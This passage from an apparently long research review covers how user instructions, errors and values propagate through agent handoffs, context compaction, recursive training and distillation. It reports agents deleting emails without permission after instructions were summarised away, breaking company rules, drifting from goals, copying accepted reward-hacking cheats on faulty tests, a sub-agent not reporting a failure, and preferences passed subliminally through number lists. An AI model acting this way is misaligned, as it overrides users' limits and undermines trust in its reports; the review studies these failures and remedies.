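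Access to the source therefore protects a chain only if the agent gives the source enough weight, and having it in the prompt doesn't guarantee that. However, these experiments had only one handoff, and most of the drafts came from GPT-4o mini, an old and fairly weak model. Drafts from stronger models contained fewer errors, but the remaining errors could still override correct answers.

Drafts also helped in many cases, especially when the second agent would otherwise have been wrong. The benefits and harms nearly canceled, with a net effect of −0.6 percentage points (95% interval −4.1 to 3.3). A system that removed all messages would therefore gain little or nothing on average and lose a lot where the first agent was right.

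Removing only the suspicious drafts could help, but the filter would have to be accurate. On database queries, removing a wrong draft raised accuracy by 10.9 points, while removing a correct one lowered it by about 20.7. If a share *p* of the removed drafts is wrong, the filter breaks even when

10.9*p* = 20.7(1 − *p*)

which gives *p* ≈ 0.66. On one set of questions that required combining several passages, where wrong drafts did little harm, the same calculation gives 94%. Telling the second agent exactly where the draft went wrong worked better than a general warning, and pointing to the wrong place did not help. But a system that can locate the error has already done most of the checking.

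## Do a user's instructions survive summaries and delegation?

A user usually gives an instruction such as "ask before deleting anything" only once, and it exists only in the conversation. If a summary leaves it out, later summaries can't restore it, and the agent does whatever it would do by default. The agents in Gong and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, could have checked a bad draft against the evidence in their prompt.

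A user's instructions can also be lost in delegation. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), an ordinary sub-agent (an agent that another agent starts for part of a task) begins with a fresh context, so the handbook recommends that every brief state the permitted actions. In *MS-Eval* (2026), a benchmark of delegation, a sub-agent inherits its parent's tools and permissions by default, but its brief has to be self-contained. If the parent can delete files, the sub-agent can too by default, but it won't receive the user's instruction not to delete them unless the brief includes it.

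A sub-agent can also fail to pass information back to the agent that gave it the task. In one case from *Lost in Delegation* (2026), a sub-agent could not open a World Bank page because the site blocked automated visitors. It did not report this, so the agent above it kept sending requests that failed in the same way.

*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026), a theoretical paper, warns that a "generic prior" may override a user's preference during delegation. If so, an agent that loses a user's rule should behave like one that never had it.

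### Emails deleted without permission

In February 2026, Summer Yue, an AI alignment director at Meta, posted on X that the agent OpenClaw had started deleting the emails in Yue's inbox despite an instruction to confirm before acting. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) based an experiment on this incident in *Lost in Context Compaction*. They show that compaction can cause a loss like Yue's, but they don't establish that it did in Yue's case.

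An agent running OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b received a request to suggest emails for deletion, with the instruction "don't act until I tell you to." Once the context exceeded 100,000 tokens, the system replaced it with a summary. A scripted message such as "continue" then prompted the agent to carry on, without authorizing any deletion. The agent deleted at least one email after the summary in 30 of 100 sessions, and never did so before it.

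The summary kept the instruction in 25 of the 100 sessions. The agent deleted emails in 2 of those 25 (8%) and in 28 of the other 75 (37%).

Repeating the instruction immediately after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13. Some deletions may have persisted because the summary had changed the task as well as dropped the instruction. In one session that Wang and colleagues describe, the summary turned the request for suggestions into a task of deleting promotional emails and spam. Cleaning out an inbox may be a more typical request than listing candidates for deletion, in which case a prior could have shaped the summary, but one example can't establish that.

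### Which instructions disappear

Wang and colleagues also wrote 15 instructions of different kinds and planted them in long histories of chats, tool use and web research. In the standard test, the instruction was in the first user message, about 100,000 tokens before the end. On average, the summaries kept 17% of the planted instructions. They lost rules about how to reach an answer most often. Preferences between equally good answers were among the best preserved, but the highest rate for any type was 36%.

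One summarizer kept 24% of the rules in tool-use histories, but 38% when the rules were called important. Instructions near the end of a history were usually kept more often than those at the start, and instructions in short histories were kept more often than those in long ones. In tool-use histories of only 10,000 tokens, the share kept reached about 90%.

Part of the loss may come from how Wang and colleagues built each chat history from an average of 128 separate conversations, since a summarizer could have treated an early instruction as part of a finished topic. But when they used 126 instructions that already occurred in coding tasks, no summarizer kept more than 28.6% of them.

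Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, found much better preservation in 44 real coding sessions. Of 269 requirements and limits that users had given, 81% survived the next compaction. However, the losses were uneven:

| Type of instruction | Share lost |
|---|---|
| What to build | 6.2% |
| How to work | 35.9% |
| What not to do or touch | 36.8% |

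When a summary leaves out some of a user's instructions, an agent can often work out from its own files what it is building, but the files rarely show what it must leave alone. Omissions therefore consistently shift the remaining instructions toward getting the job done with fewer limits, even if the summarizer adds nothing.

If the same rates applied at every compaction, 25% of the limits would remain after three, compared with 83% of the requirements about what to build. In practice, the loss may slow down. Salle and colleagues had several models rebuild existing programs under three rules against cheating: no copying the original, no using the internet, and no wrapping or deriving from the original. On average, the first summary omitted 0.92 of the three rules and the tenth omitted 1.93. At a constant loss of 31% per summary, fewer than 0.1 rules would have remained by the tenth, but about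 one did. Differences between models could explain the slowdown, since GPT-5.3-Codex's summaries omitted an average of 2.73 rules and Claude Opus 4.6's omitted 0.51.

The models lost these rules even though the summary prompt included an explicit instruction to keep constraints that should persist. The timing of compaction hardly affected most models' task scores, so testing only the finished product would not have revealed the problem. But the cheating that Salle and colleagues observed began before the first compaction, so the loss of the rules did not start it. An agent that is already breaking a rule may also be less likely to write it into its summary.

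Keeping a separate list of instructions works much better than relying on the summary. Wang and colleagues had a small model read only the user's messages, record any lasting instructions, and append them to each summary. This preserved over 90% of the planted instructions.

### What agents do without the rule

In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) compared agents that had lost a rule with agents that had never received it. Each of nine tasks began with a rule, continued with unrelated work, and ended with a request that would break the rule. One rule prohibited emails to anyone outside the company, and the user later asked the agent to send a contract to an outside lawyer. Across seven models, agents broke the rule in 0% of runs when it was still visible, 30% after compaction, and 47% when they had never received it.

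The 30% figure includes runs in which the summary preserved the rule. Chen had three models check whether the rule had survived in 81 of the compacted runs. Agents never broke the rule in the 18 runs where it had survived, and broke it in 40% of the 63 where it had not. We would expect that rate to be close to the 47% for agents without any rule if losing a rule returns an agent to its default, and it is, though the two figures come from different sets of runs.

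Chen got more direct evidence by editing the summary by hand. GLM-5.1 violated the rule in 60% of runs when the summary omitted it and in none when Chen added it back to the same summary.

The effect of losing a rule also depended on the models' defaults. Compaction raised violations of arbitrary company rules, such as a $100 spending limit, by 50 percentage points, but raised violations of safety norms, such as not revealing someone's Social Security number, by only 6. Training had already made the models reluctant to break those norms, so they depended less on the written rule.

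Chen also had models act on one another's summaries. The table shows how often agents then violated company rules, with 15 runs per combination.

| Who wrote the summary | DeepSeek V4 Flash as agent | GLM-5.1 as agent | Claude Sonnet 4.6 as agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM-5.1 | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60% | 53% | 47% |

Chen concludes that the summarizer, not the agent, causes the failure. This understates the agent's role, since DeepSeek's summaries led to violations in 33% of runs with one agent and 93% with another. More likely, the summarizer determines whether the rule stays in the summary, and the agent's defaults affect what it does if the rule is missing.

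These rates probably overstate the everyday risk, because Chen deliberately kept the summaries very short. When the summary limit rose from 15 to 300 words, the share of rules that survived rose from 23% to 88%. Compaction caused no additional violations when the rule was in a system message that the software never summarized.

A model's defaults can return even while a rule against them remains in the context. Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, gave agents formatting rules at the start of a long debugging session. With many tool descriptions also in the context, Mistral Large 3 obeyed a ban on bullet points 73% of the time at turn 5 and 33% at turn 16, but included a required incident number every time. The difference could come from a habit of writing bullet points, or the model may have copied the incident number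 from its earlier replies, which gave it nothing similar to copy for the ban. Gemma 4 31B, however, almost never broke either kind of rule.

Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, found a similar pull toward trained values. They instructed GPT-5 mini to skip a security check for speed, and added code comments arguing for the check. By the ninth of 12 tasks, the model ignored the instruction in every run. It drifted far less when they reversed the instruction and the arguments. However, the pull was generally weak without the comments, and its direction depended on the model. Grok Code Fast 1 stopped following an instruction to protect privacy when comments argued for more useful data.

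### Taking over another agent's habits

In other experiments, some agents abandoned an instruction because an earlier agent had. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, told models to maximize profit in a simulated stock market while messages from stakeholders urged them to reduce emissions. Newer models resisted this pressure almost perfectly for 30 steps. But when they took over from GPT-4o mini, which had given in, Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift, even though the instruction to maximize profit was still in their prompt. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini returned to that goal.

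The same models had resisted the same pressure without GPT-4o mini's record, so the record must have made the difference. In another test, each model pursued profit for 15 steps before its instructions changed to reducing emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit, so the record did not simply push models toward a preference for low emissions. By then the stakeholder messages also favored profit, so this test doesn't isolate the record's effect as cleanly.

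The drift score also exaggerates some changes in goals. In some runs, models bought the right stocks with new money but did not sell the wrong ones they had inherited. The score counts this as drift, though it looks more like a failure to correct old holdings.

Distance from the instruction is probably not the main cause of drift. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025), which introduced the trading simulation, found less drift after a long filler message than after a record of repeated, random replies from the agent. It attributes this to models continuing the patterns in the record.

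### How one accepted cheat spreads

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested whether agents would copy behavior that their instructions prohibited. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which correct code could not pass. The instructions banned code written to fit particular tests and told agents to report if the task was impossible. The agents that worked alone all ran GPT-5.6 Luna, and 7% of them cheated.

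Agents in teams could read the code their teammates had submitted in the previous round. An automatic label marked each submission as accepted if it passed the visible tests. Among agents that saw a cheating submission marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

That comparison comes from live teams, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. For instance, some problems are probably harder to cheat on, and teams without cheats may have faced more of them. Vaid removed this difficulty by also planting the records. Adding one accepted cheat to a record raised the cheating rate from 9% to 86% for GPT-4.1, from 17% to 58% for GPT-5.6 Terra, and from 44% to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna.

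The effect is large, but Luna's starting rate of 44% suggests that it already tended to cheat. Vaid traced much of this tendency to a sentence in the instructions saying that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. With that sentence, 30 of 68 agents cheated without having seen anyone else do so, compared with 4 of 68 when it was absent. A teammate's accepted cheat therefore strengthened Luna's existing tendency as well as providing an example.

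To separate the effect of approval from that of seeing an example, Vaid showed agents the same cheat with different labels. Adding a note that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance lowered the cheating rate from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, yet 34% of the agents that then saw a cheat also cheated. Approval clearly matters, but rejected cheats can also spread, perhaps because they show agents how to pass the test. In the experiment where Vaid checked for copying, the cheating agents had all written their own code, so they had adopted a strategy and not just copied text.

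Honest agents could slow the spread of cheating if they spoke up early. After a teammate's warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat had no label, but 82% did if the record already marked it as accepted. In networks of 256 agents with one planted cheater and no labels, 30% cheated after three more rounds, compared with 12% when honest agents posted warnings. None of the 3,055 agents in these networks cheated on a second problem, so the spread depends heavily on the task.

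It also depends on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 runs and reported the faulty test every time.

### Teams in which nobody checks

AI teams can also neglect a goal without losing the instruction or copying a bad example. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) asked agents to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost below $1,000 per patient. No program could do both on the test data, so the agents had to choose a balance between detection and cost.

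A single agent usually favored safety more than a team did. Each team had a manager and eight coders, all running the same Claude model. The single agent's program caught a larger share of sepsis cases than the team's, by 59 percentage points with Mythos Preview and 36 with Opus 4.7, but only about 1 with Sonnet 4.6. A large gap on one task doesn't imply a large gap on another. On a second task, building a news recommender that avoids misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points.

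Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency to leave a problem to others when several could deal with it. Teams less often tested the complete program, noticed harmful results or tried to fix them. Adjusting for these three behaviors shrank the average gap from 24 points to 4. This statistical association doesn't prove that the behaviors caused the gap. On the news task, the behaviors consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

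In one attempted remedy, the manager wrote a safety specification for the whole system and gave it to every coder before work began. On the sepsis task, this raised the teams' average score by 15 points, but the effect varied between models. Teams did not test more or find more problems, and Srinivasan and colleagues think the specification instead made individual decisions more cautious. Making one coder responsible for safety, with authority to change any file, raised the score by 26 points, and combining the two remedies raised it by 32. The combination was also the most reliable remedy on the news task, though it only partly closed the gap for Opus 4.6. Group chats and mutual reviews did not help reliably. A written goal therefore has some effect on its own, but it works better when someone is responsible for checking the result.

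### Defaults or imitation?

After compaction, agents that fail are mostly returning to their defaults. In Chen's tests, no earlier agent had broken the rule, so there was no violation to imitate, and agents that lost the rule behaved much like agents that had never had one. The trading and cheating experiments show imitation, because the instruction was still in the prompt and a record of someone else violating it changed the outcome. Srinivasan and colleagues' experiments show a third cause, a narrow role in a team, since the same models made safer choices when they worked alone.

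What one agent passes to the next affects which failure is more likely. Vaid gave agents a second problem and an empty record after they had finished the first. Within the same conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem cheated on the second, compared with 32% of the others. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes, the figures were 39% and 32%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A short note can therefore keep a bad example from spreading, just as a summary can drop a user's limit. But written handoffs don't always stop bad examples, since the wrong answers in Gong and colleagues' drafts did spread.

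Liu found that chains lose less task knowledge when agents can consult the full record. A full record would also preserve the user's limits, but it would show each new agent every violation of them. A separate list of instructions, like the one Wang and colleagues tested, preserves the limits without showing agents the violations.

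## What happens when models are trained on other models' text?

In recursive training, each generation of models is trained on text from the previous one, whereas agents that pass notes to one another keep the same weights. Quality or diversity can decline over these generations, which researchers call model collapse. Much of this decline would occur even in a model with no priors to drift toward.

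### Collapse without a prior

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three sources of error. The first is sampling error, which arises because a finite sample misses some rare cases by chance. The second is a model too limited for the data, such as a single bell curve fitted to two separate clusters. The third is imperfect fitting, since a training procedure can settle on the wrong answer even with unlimited data and a flexible enough model. Sampling error has no preferred direction, but the other two can push a chain in a consistent direction and would be part of the prior under Griffiths and Kalish's broad definition.

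The simplest chain has almost nothing but sampling error. Draw *M* numbers from a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) and fit a new curve by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the mean and variance that make the sample most probable. Then draw *M* numbers from the fitted curve, fit again, and so on. The fitted variance is the average squared distance from the sample's own mean. That mean lies in the middle of the numbers that happened to come up, so the variance tends to come out slightly too small:

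E[σ²ₜ₊₁] = (1 − 1/*M*) σ²ₜ

With *M* = 100, the expected variance falls by 1% per round. After 100 rounds it is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, of the original.

This collapse happens without a prior. Nothing in the procedure favors one mean over another, so the mean wanders at random as the variance shrinks. After 100 rounds, chains that started with a mean of 10 still average 10, and chains that started at 0 still average 0. Each chain loses its diversity, but the two groups don't converge. Bayesian learners would instead move toward their prior mean from both starting points. By the earlier formula for learners who see *m* examples, those whose prior is as wide as the data would keep only about 37% of their original distance from that mean after 100 rounds.

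The expected variance overstates how much variance a typical chain keeps. A few chains keep a high variance by chance and raise the average, while the median chain has only about 13% of its variance left. Shumailov and colleagues prove that the variance goes to zero with probability 1 even if each round uses the unbiased estimate, which corrects the 1% shortfall. The expected variance then stays constant, but random gains and losses multiply, so a 10% rise followed by a 10% fall leaves 99% of the original variance. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) argues that researchers should judge collapse by single chains, because developers of large models can't afford to run many and average them.

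Words can disappear in the same way. Suppose each model in a chain reproduces the exact word frequencies of its training text. A word that makes up 1% of the text has a 37% chance of being absent from a sample of 100 words, and if it is absent, no later model can produce it. Eventually only one word is left, and each word's chance of being that one equals its share of the original text. The coin chains that only copied ended in all heads or all tails for the same reason.

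### From church towers to jackrabbits

The experiment that made model collapse widely known used OPT-125M, a small language model from Meta. Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned it on Wikipedia articles, then prompted it with each 64-token block of those articles to write the next 64 tokens. They trained the next generation of the model on this output. They ran each chain of models five times.

Perplexity on real articles rose from 20 to 28 when later generations were trained without any of the original text. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text, and a perplexity of 20 is as bad as guessing among 20 equally likely tokens. When each generation was also trained on a random 10% of the original data, performance declined only slightly. Even without it, the models remained far better than OPT-125M before any fine-tuning, whose perplexity was 115.

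The samples look worse than these numbers suggest. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the first model continued with a muddled account of Revival architecture. The fifth generation produced a long list of languages, and the ninth a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colors.

Later generations increasingly wrote text to which the first model assigned a high probability, along with some text that it would almost never have produced. The increase in probable text is drift toward the first model's priors, but the method of generation may have caused it. Shumailov and colleagues used beam search, which looks for highly probable continuations instead of sampling, much like the learners who always pick the most likely language. They tested whether repetitive text was to blame by penalizing repetition, and the models did even worse, but this test doesn't show whether beam search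 contributed to the drift.

The chain also kept some contact with its source, because every generation generated text by continuing blocks of the original articles, and later generations started from the model that had done best on those articles. All the chains began with the same articles, so the experiment can't show that chains with different starting points converge.

### Replacing old data or keeping it

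Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared chains that discard old data with chains that keep it. They trained small models on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, and had each model write a new collection of the same size. The new stories replaced the old ones in one condition and were added to them in the other. They trained a new model from scratch in each round.

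The table shows the loss of a 9-million-parameter version of GPT-2 on unseen original stories. Loss is the logarithm of perplexity, so lower is better. The size-matched condition used as many stories as the accumulated collection, but all of them came from the latest model.

| Setting | Round 1 | Round 4, kept | Round 4, size-matched | Round 4, replaced | Round 10, replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
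| Temperature 1 | 1.82 | 1.74 | 2.18 | 2.39 | 2.91 |
| Temperature 0.3 | 1.82 | 1.75 | not tested | 5.82 | 9.85 |
| Temperature 1, a fifth of the stories | 2.56 | 2.28 | 2.91 | 3.21 | 3.72 |

After ten rounds of replacing the old stories with generated ones, perplexity had risen from about 6 to 18 at temperature 1, and to about 19,000 at temperature 0.3. The lower temperature, which favors more likely continuations, therefore made the collapse far worse. Temperature hardly mattered when the old stories were kept.

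A simple linear model helps to explain the difference. Each generation fits a line to noisy data, then generates new noisy data from the fitted line. If the first model has an error of 1, the error after *n* rounds is

- replaced: *n*
- size-matched: 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*n*
- kept: 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*n*²

After 100 rounds these come to 100, 5.2 and 1.63. The last sum never exceeds π²/6 (about 1.64), however long the chain runs. When old data are kept, the *i*th batch makes up 1/*i* of the collection, so its noise adds 1/*i*² to the squared error. The original data's share also shrinks toward zero, but by then most of the synthetic data come from models that were still close to the original.

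The loss improved slightly, from 1.82 to 1.74, because later models in the accumulating chains had more text to train on. This doesn't show that synthetic stories are as good as the originals. When a chain started with a fifth of the original stories, its accumulated collection in round 4 was 80% as large as the full original collection, but the model's loss was 2.28, compared with 1.82 for the full original collection. Training three times on the same small set of original stories gave a lower loss, 1.99.

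In a parallel experiment with pictures of faces, the error still rose slowly even with the old data kept, and details such as glasses and accessories became rarer in the generated faces. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, not people, wrote TinyStories, the original data in the story experiment.

### What counts as collapse?

Whether these accumulating chains collapsed depends on the definition. Gerstgrasser and colleagues count a chain as collapsed only if its error grows without limit, which didn't happen here. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) counts a model as collapsed if it does much worse than one trained on the same amount of natural data. The gap between 2.28 and 1.82 suggests that the same chain could count as collapsed under that definition.

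Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions in 28 papers. They can be sorted as follows:

| What changes | Definitions of collapse |
|---|---|
| Error on real data | It rises catastrophically; it rises at all; it grows without limit |
| Shape of the output | Diversity vanishes; whole categories disappear or merge; rare cases disappear; content appears that the real data would never contain |
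| Value of more data | Additional data improve the model less than they used to |

Most of these definitions describe loss or general damage. Invented content could be evidence of a prior, but only if it resembles what the model tends to produce by default. None of the eight definitions requires chains with different starting texts to converge, so a paper can demonstrate collapse under any of them without testing whether they do.

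Authors sometimes switch definitions of collapse within a paper. The 2023 version of Shumailov and colleagues' paper defined collapse by the loss of rare cases and the merging of categories, then proved that the error of a chain of Gaussians grows without limit. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that this error grows because the mean drifts away from its original value, and that it would grow even if no rare cases were lost.

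Much of the dispute about keeping old data is of this kind. *Strong Model Collapse* (2024) concludes that collapse persists even if only a small fraction of the training data is synthetic. The paper compares a mixture of real and synthetic data with real data alone as datasets grow very large, so its result is compatible with an error that stays bounded over many rounds. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) describes continuing disagreement about whether keeping old data prevents collapse or only delays it. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) notes that keeping old data avoids collapse only under certain mathematical regularity conditions.

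Schaeffer and colleagues expect some rare content to disappear but no catastrophic failure of future models, partly because old data remain available after each round of training. They calculate that with today's amounts of data, it could take trillions of generations before only one outcome remained, even if each generation's data completely replaced the last. Rare facts can disappear much sooner, and a larger dataset protects them only if they appear in it more often. If a fact appears once in a dataset of any size, and the next dataset is a random sample of equal size, the fact will be missing about 37% of the time.

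### Synthetic text in realistic amounts

Developers usually train models on a mix of human and synthetic text rather than only on a predecessor's raw output, and they often generate the synthetic text from human documents. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025) is the largest test of such mixtures. It covers over 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters, trained on up to 200 billion tokens. An older model, Mistral 7B, produced the synthetic text by either rewriting web pages or writing new textbook chapters from brief outlines.

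With large amounts of data, a mixture of one-third rewritten and two-thirds ordinary web text reached a given loss five to ten times faster than web text alone. Textbooks alone and a mixture with 67% textbooks both did notably worse than web text alone, but a mixture with 33% textbooks overtook it after about 20 billion tokens.

This difference fits the theory that vaguer messages leave more for the prior to fill in. A model expanding an outline has to supply most of the facts and examples itself, whereas a model rewriting a page can take them from the page. But Kang and colleagues measured loss on mostly non-textbook writing, so the textbooks could also have done worse because their style didn't match. Rewritten pages from Llama 3 70B were no better as training data than those from the smaller 8B version, and in one style they were consistently worse.

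Training only on synthetic text can work for one generation if the text is based on human sources. *It's All Training* (2026) describes a dataset of questions, answers and reasoning that models generated from 58,698 Wikipedia articles. A model with 600 million parameters trained on this dataset beat two otherwise identical models, one trained on Wikipedia and the other on educational documents, by 16 to 17 points on multiple-choice tests. It did less well than some comparable open models on tests that depend on broad knowledge of the web, which its limited set of sources would explain.

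When the developers prompted a single large model with rotating instructions, its questions still fell into a narrow range of phrasings and formats. They therefore trained a separate model to write questions. To force variety, they chose each question's type, style, user profile and other features at random instead of leaving them to the model's defaults.

Both studies trained only one generation on synthetic text. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) describes collapse as inevitable in chains that never receive real data, and good results from one generation don't contradict that. If a second generation's training text were based on the first generation's answers instead of on Wikipedia, the chain would lose its source of real data.

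### Does language change as iterated learning predicts?

*Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* uses longer chains to test whether iterated learning explains which parts of language change. Guo, Wu and Yiu ran LLaMA-2 and Mistral, both with 7 billion parameters, for ten generations with five random seeds each. At every generation, a model wrote 50,000 passages, and the researchers fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original base model on those passages alone.

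Their main measure was compositional structure, the extent to which sentences with similar meanings have similar forms. For example, "Anna sent a card to Tom" and "The coach handed a medal to the winner" describe the same kind of event and share a grammatical pattern, so pairs like this raise the score. Human-written text scored 0.43.

In the three conditions, the next generation received all the passages, a random 70% of them, or the best 70%. A larger model chose the best passages by testing whether each one could be used to answer questions, was free of contradictions, and kept its meaning when summarized. The table shows the results for LLaMA-2.

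| Condition | Starting text | Generation 3 | Generation 5 | Generation 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.31 |
| Random 70% | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| Best 70% | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.48 |

Guo and colleagues argue that the rise followed by a fall is a unique sign of iterated learning, because ordinary collapse would produce only a steady decline. In their account, repeated learning first makes language more regular. If the language doesn't also have to work for communication, this regularization goes too far and the structure degenerates. Kirby and colleagues described the same trade-off between learning and communication in human languages.

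Ordinary loss could also produce this rise and fall. If unusual sentence patterns disappear first, the remaining sentences become more uniform and the score rises. Later, as text becomes garbled or repetitive, the score falls. Guo and colleagues found that the variety of meanings stayed almost constant during the rise, but the variety of forms, on the same kind of measure, had already dropped from 9.8 to 9.2. They did not simulate ordinary collapse to see what curve it produces. Ren and colleagues' version of iterated learning predicts that biases grow steadily, so the theory doesn't always predict a rise and fall.

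A control experiment weakens one alternative explanation, that the early rise came from cleaning up messy human text. Guo and colleagues started another set of LLaMA-2 chains from artificial text with perfectly regular grammar. The score still rose from 0.52 to 0.54 before falling to 0.33, though a rise of 0.02 is small when the final scores of the five main chains ranged from 0.29 to 0.33. The control is better evidence of convergence, since chains that began 0.11 apart ended 0.02 apart. But both started above the endpoint, so their scores could have been falling to the same minimum as the text became garbled.

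The score of 0.31 may also not be the base model's prior, contrary to what Guo and colleagues suggest. In their published algorithm, the base model generates the first round of text before any fine-tuning, and that text scored 0.43. A chain of Bayesian learners that starts at the prior should stay there, but this chain moved away. The sampling settings may explain the shift, since they favored more likely tokens, and lower temperatures led to lower final scores (0.24 at temperature 0.5 and 0.37 at 1.0).

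Other results fit both theories. The rarest quarter of sentence constructions kept 32% of their diversity and the most common quarter kept 88%, but random sampling also removes rare items first. Constructions that depend on context, such as rhetorical questions, disappeared earlier than simple statements. Guo and colleagues say that ordinary collapse can't explain this order, but more common constructions also tended to survive longer (*r* = 0.73).

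The strongest evidence of a directional pull comes from verbs. Irregular forms became 43% less frequent by the tenth generation, and the models wrote sentences such as "She wringed the cloth." Deletion can't turn "wrung" into "wringed", so the models must have applied the regular rule, as people do when they have seldom heard an irregular form.

Five seeds are enough to show that the rise and fall is repeatable in these models, and Mistral followed almost the same curve. Five seeds are too few for precise estimates, though, and Guo and colleagues acknowledge that their 95% confidence intervals probably cover the true value only 81 to 83% of the time. Both models date from 2023 and are small by current standards. A more decisive test would use two base models with clearly different habits, measure those habits first, and check whether each model's habits predict where its chain ends.

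### What a quality filter preserves

Only the quality filter kept the score high. Random filtering removed just as much text and made almost no difference, so it must have mattered which text was removed. Guo and colleagues got a similar result (0.47) when a model from a different family chose the passages, so it is unlikely that the first judge simply favored text like its own.

They interpret the filter as playing the role of a listener who has to understand the message. But it might work for a simpler reason, by removing garbled passages before the next model learns from them. Testing a filter that checks only for fluent grammar would help distinguish the two explanations.

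Filtering slowed the other changes without stopping them. The vocabulary fell from about 28,400 words to 22,800 with the quality filter and 14,200 without it. Irregular verbs still declined by 15% with the filter. The compositional score ended at 0.48, higher than in the starting text or in human writing, so the filter shifted the text instead of keeping it close to the source. As in Ren and colleagues' puzzle, a check can preserve only what it tests for, and a passage containing "wringed" can pass all three of these tests.

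### When does training resemble iterated learning?

Whether the theory of iterated learning applies to a training chain depends on which weights each generation starts from and what happens to the old data. The table shows what would happen if each model were an ideal Bayesian learner.

| | Old data replaced | Old data kept |
|---|---|---|
| Every generation starts from the same base | The same prior applies again at each step, and the chain converges to it | The prior counts once, and the original text has a lasting influence |
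| Every generation starts from its predecessor | The prior counts once, and the original text has a lasting influence | Learners count old data repeatedly and become too sure of them |

Two of the cells match because Bayes' rule gives the same answer whether evidence arrives all at once or in batches. A learner that starts from the base and reads everything ends up with the same beliefs as one that starts from its predecessor's beliefs and reads only the latest batch. By the principle that Falck and colleagues tested, text that the learners produce doesn't shift their beliefs on average, but the learners do become more certain. If the first learner is 75% confident of a claim, about 75% of such chains will eventually become certain that it is true, and the rest that it is false.

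Repeated drift toward a fixed prior therefore requires that every model in the chain start from the same base model and that new data replace the old. Guo and colleagues used this design, as did He and colleagues for their chains of radiology reports. In Gerstgrasser and colleagues' replacement chains, new data also replaced old data, but the models started from random weights, so any prior came from the architecture and training procedure rather than from pretraining.

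Real networks depart from this ideal. A model that continues from its predecessor's weights can forget old material as it learns new text, which weakens the lasting influence of the original. Starting from those weights can also stabilize the chain. Schaeffer and colleagues describe a proof that a chain avoids collapse if each model stays close to the one before, the first model is good enough and enough real data remain. They knew of no frontier model up to early 2025 that had started from its predecessor's weights.

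Pre-training on the web mostly trains each new model from scratch and keeps the old data. Rare content may still disappear under these conditions, but the theory gives little reason to expect a growing pull toward the models' prior. The pull should be stronger when a developer repeatedly fine-tunes one base model on only the latest model's output.

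## Does distillation pass on a model's values or pull them elsewhere?

In distillation, a student model trained on a teacher model's output may take on the teacher's values, return to its own earlier habits, or develop values that neither model showed at the start. Researchers have observed all three outcomes, though mostly in fairly small models and often with harmless stand-ins for values, such as a favorite animal.

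### A preference passed on in numbers

In 2025, Cloud, Le and colleagues reported that a model can pass on a preference through text unrelated to that preference, which they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues repeated the experiment with open models in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026). They told a teacher model in its system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation) that it loved a certain animal. The teacher then continued lists of random three-digit numbers, and a program discarded any answer that contained anything else. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on 10,000 of the remaining answers, without the instruction about the animal, and then asked it questions such as "What is your favorite animal?"

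Qwen2.5 7B learned from a copy of itself with a preference for wolves. At the best setting, the share of its answers that mentioned wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4% with its usual system prompt. With an empty system prompt, the same trained model mentioned wolves only 12.9% of the time, so the new preference depended heavily on the system prompt.

Cloud and colleagues trace the effect to the weights that teacher and student share at the start. In a simplified version of their argument, both models start from the same weights, and fine-tuning gives the teacher its preference by adding a small change Δ. On any input, the teacher's output then differs from the student's by about *J*Δ, where the matrix *J* describes how the output responds to small changes in the weights. A training step that reduces the squared difference between the outputs changes the student's weights by η*J*ᵀ*J*Δ, where η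 is the learning rate. Multiplying this by the teacher's change gives

Δ · η*J*ᵀ*J*Δ = η‖*J*Δ‖² ≥ 0

The student's step therefore never points against the teacher's change, even if the input is a list of numbers. If the models start from different weights, the same *J* doesn't describe both, so the guarantee no longer holds.

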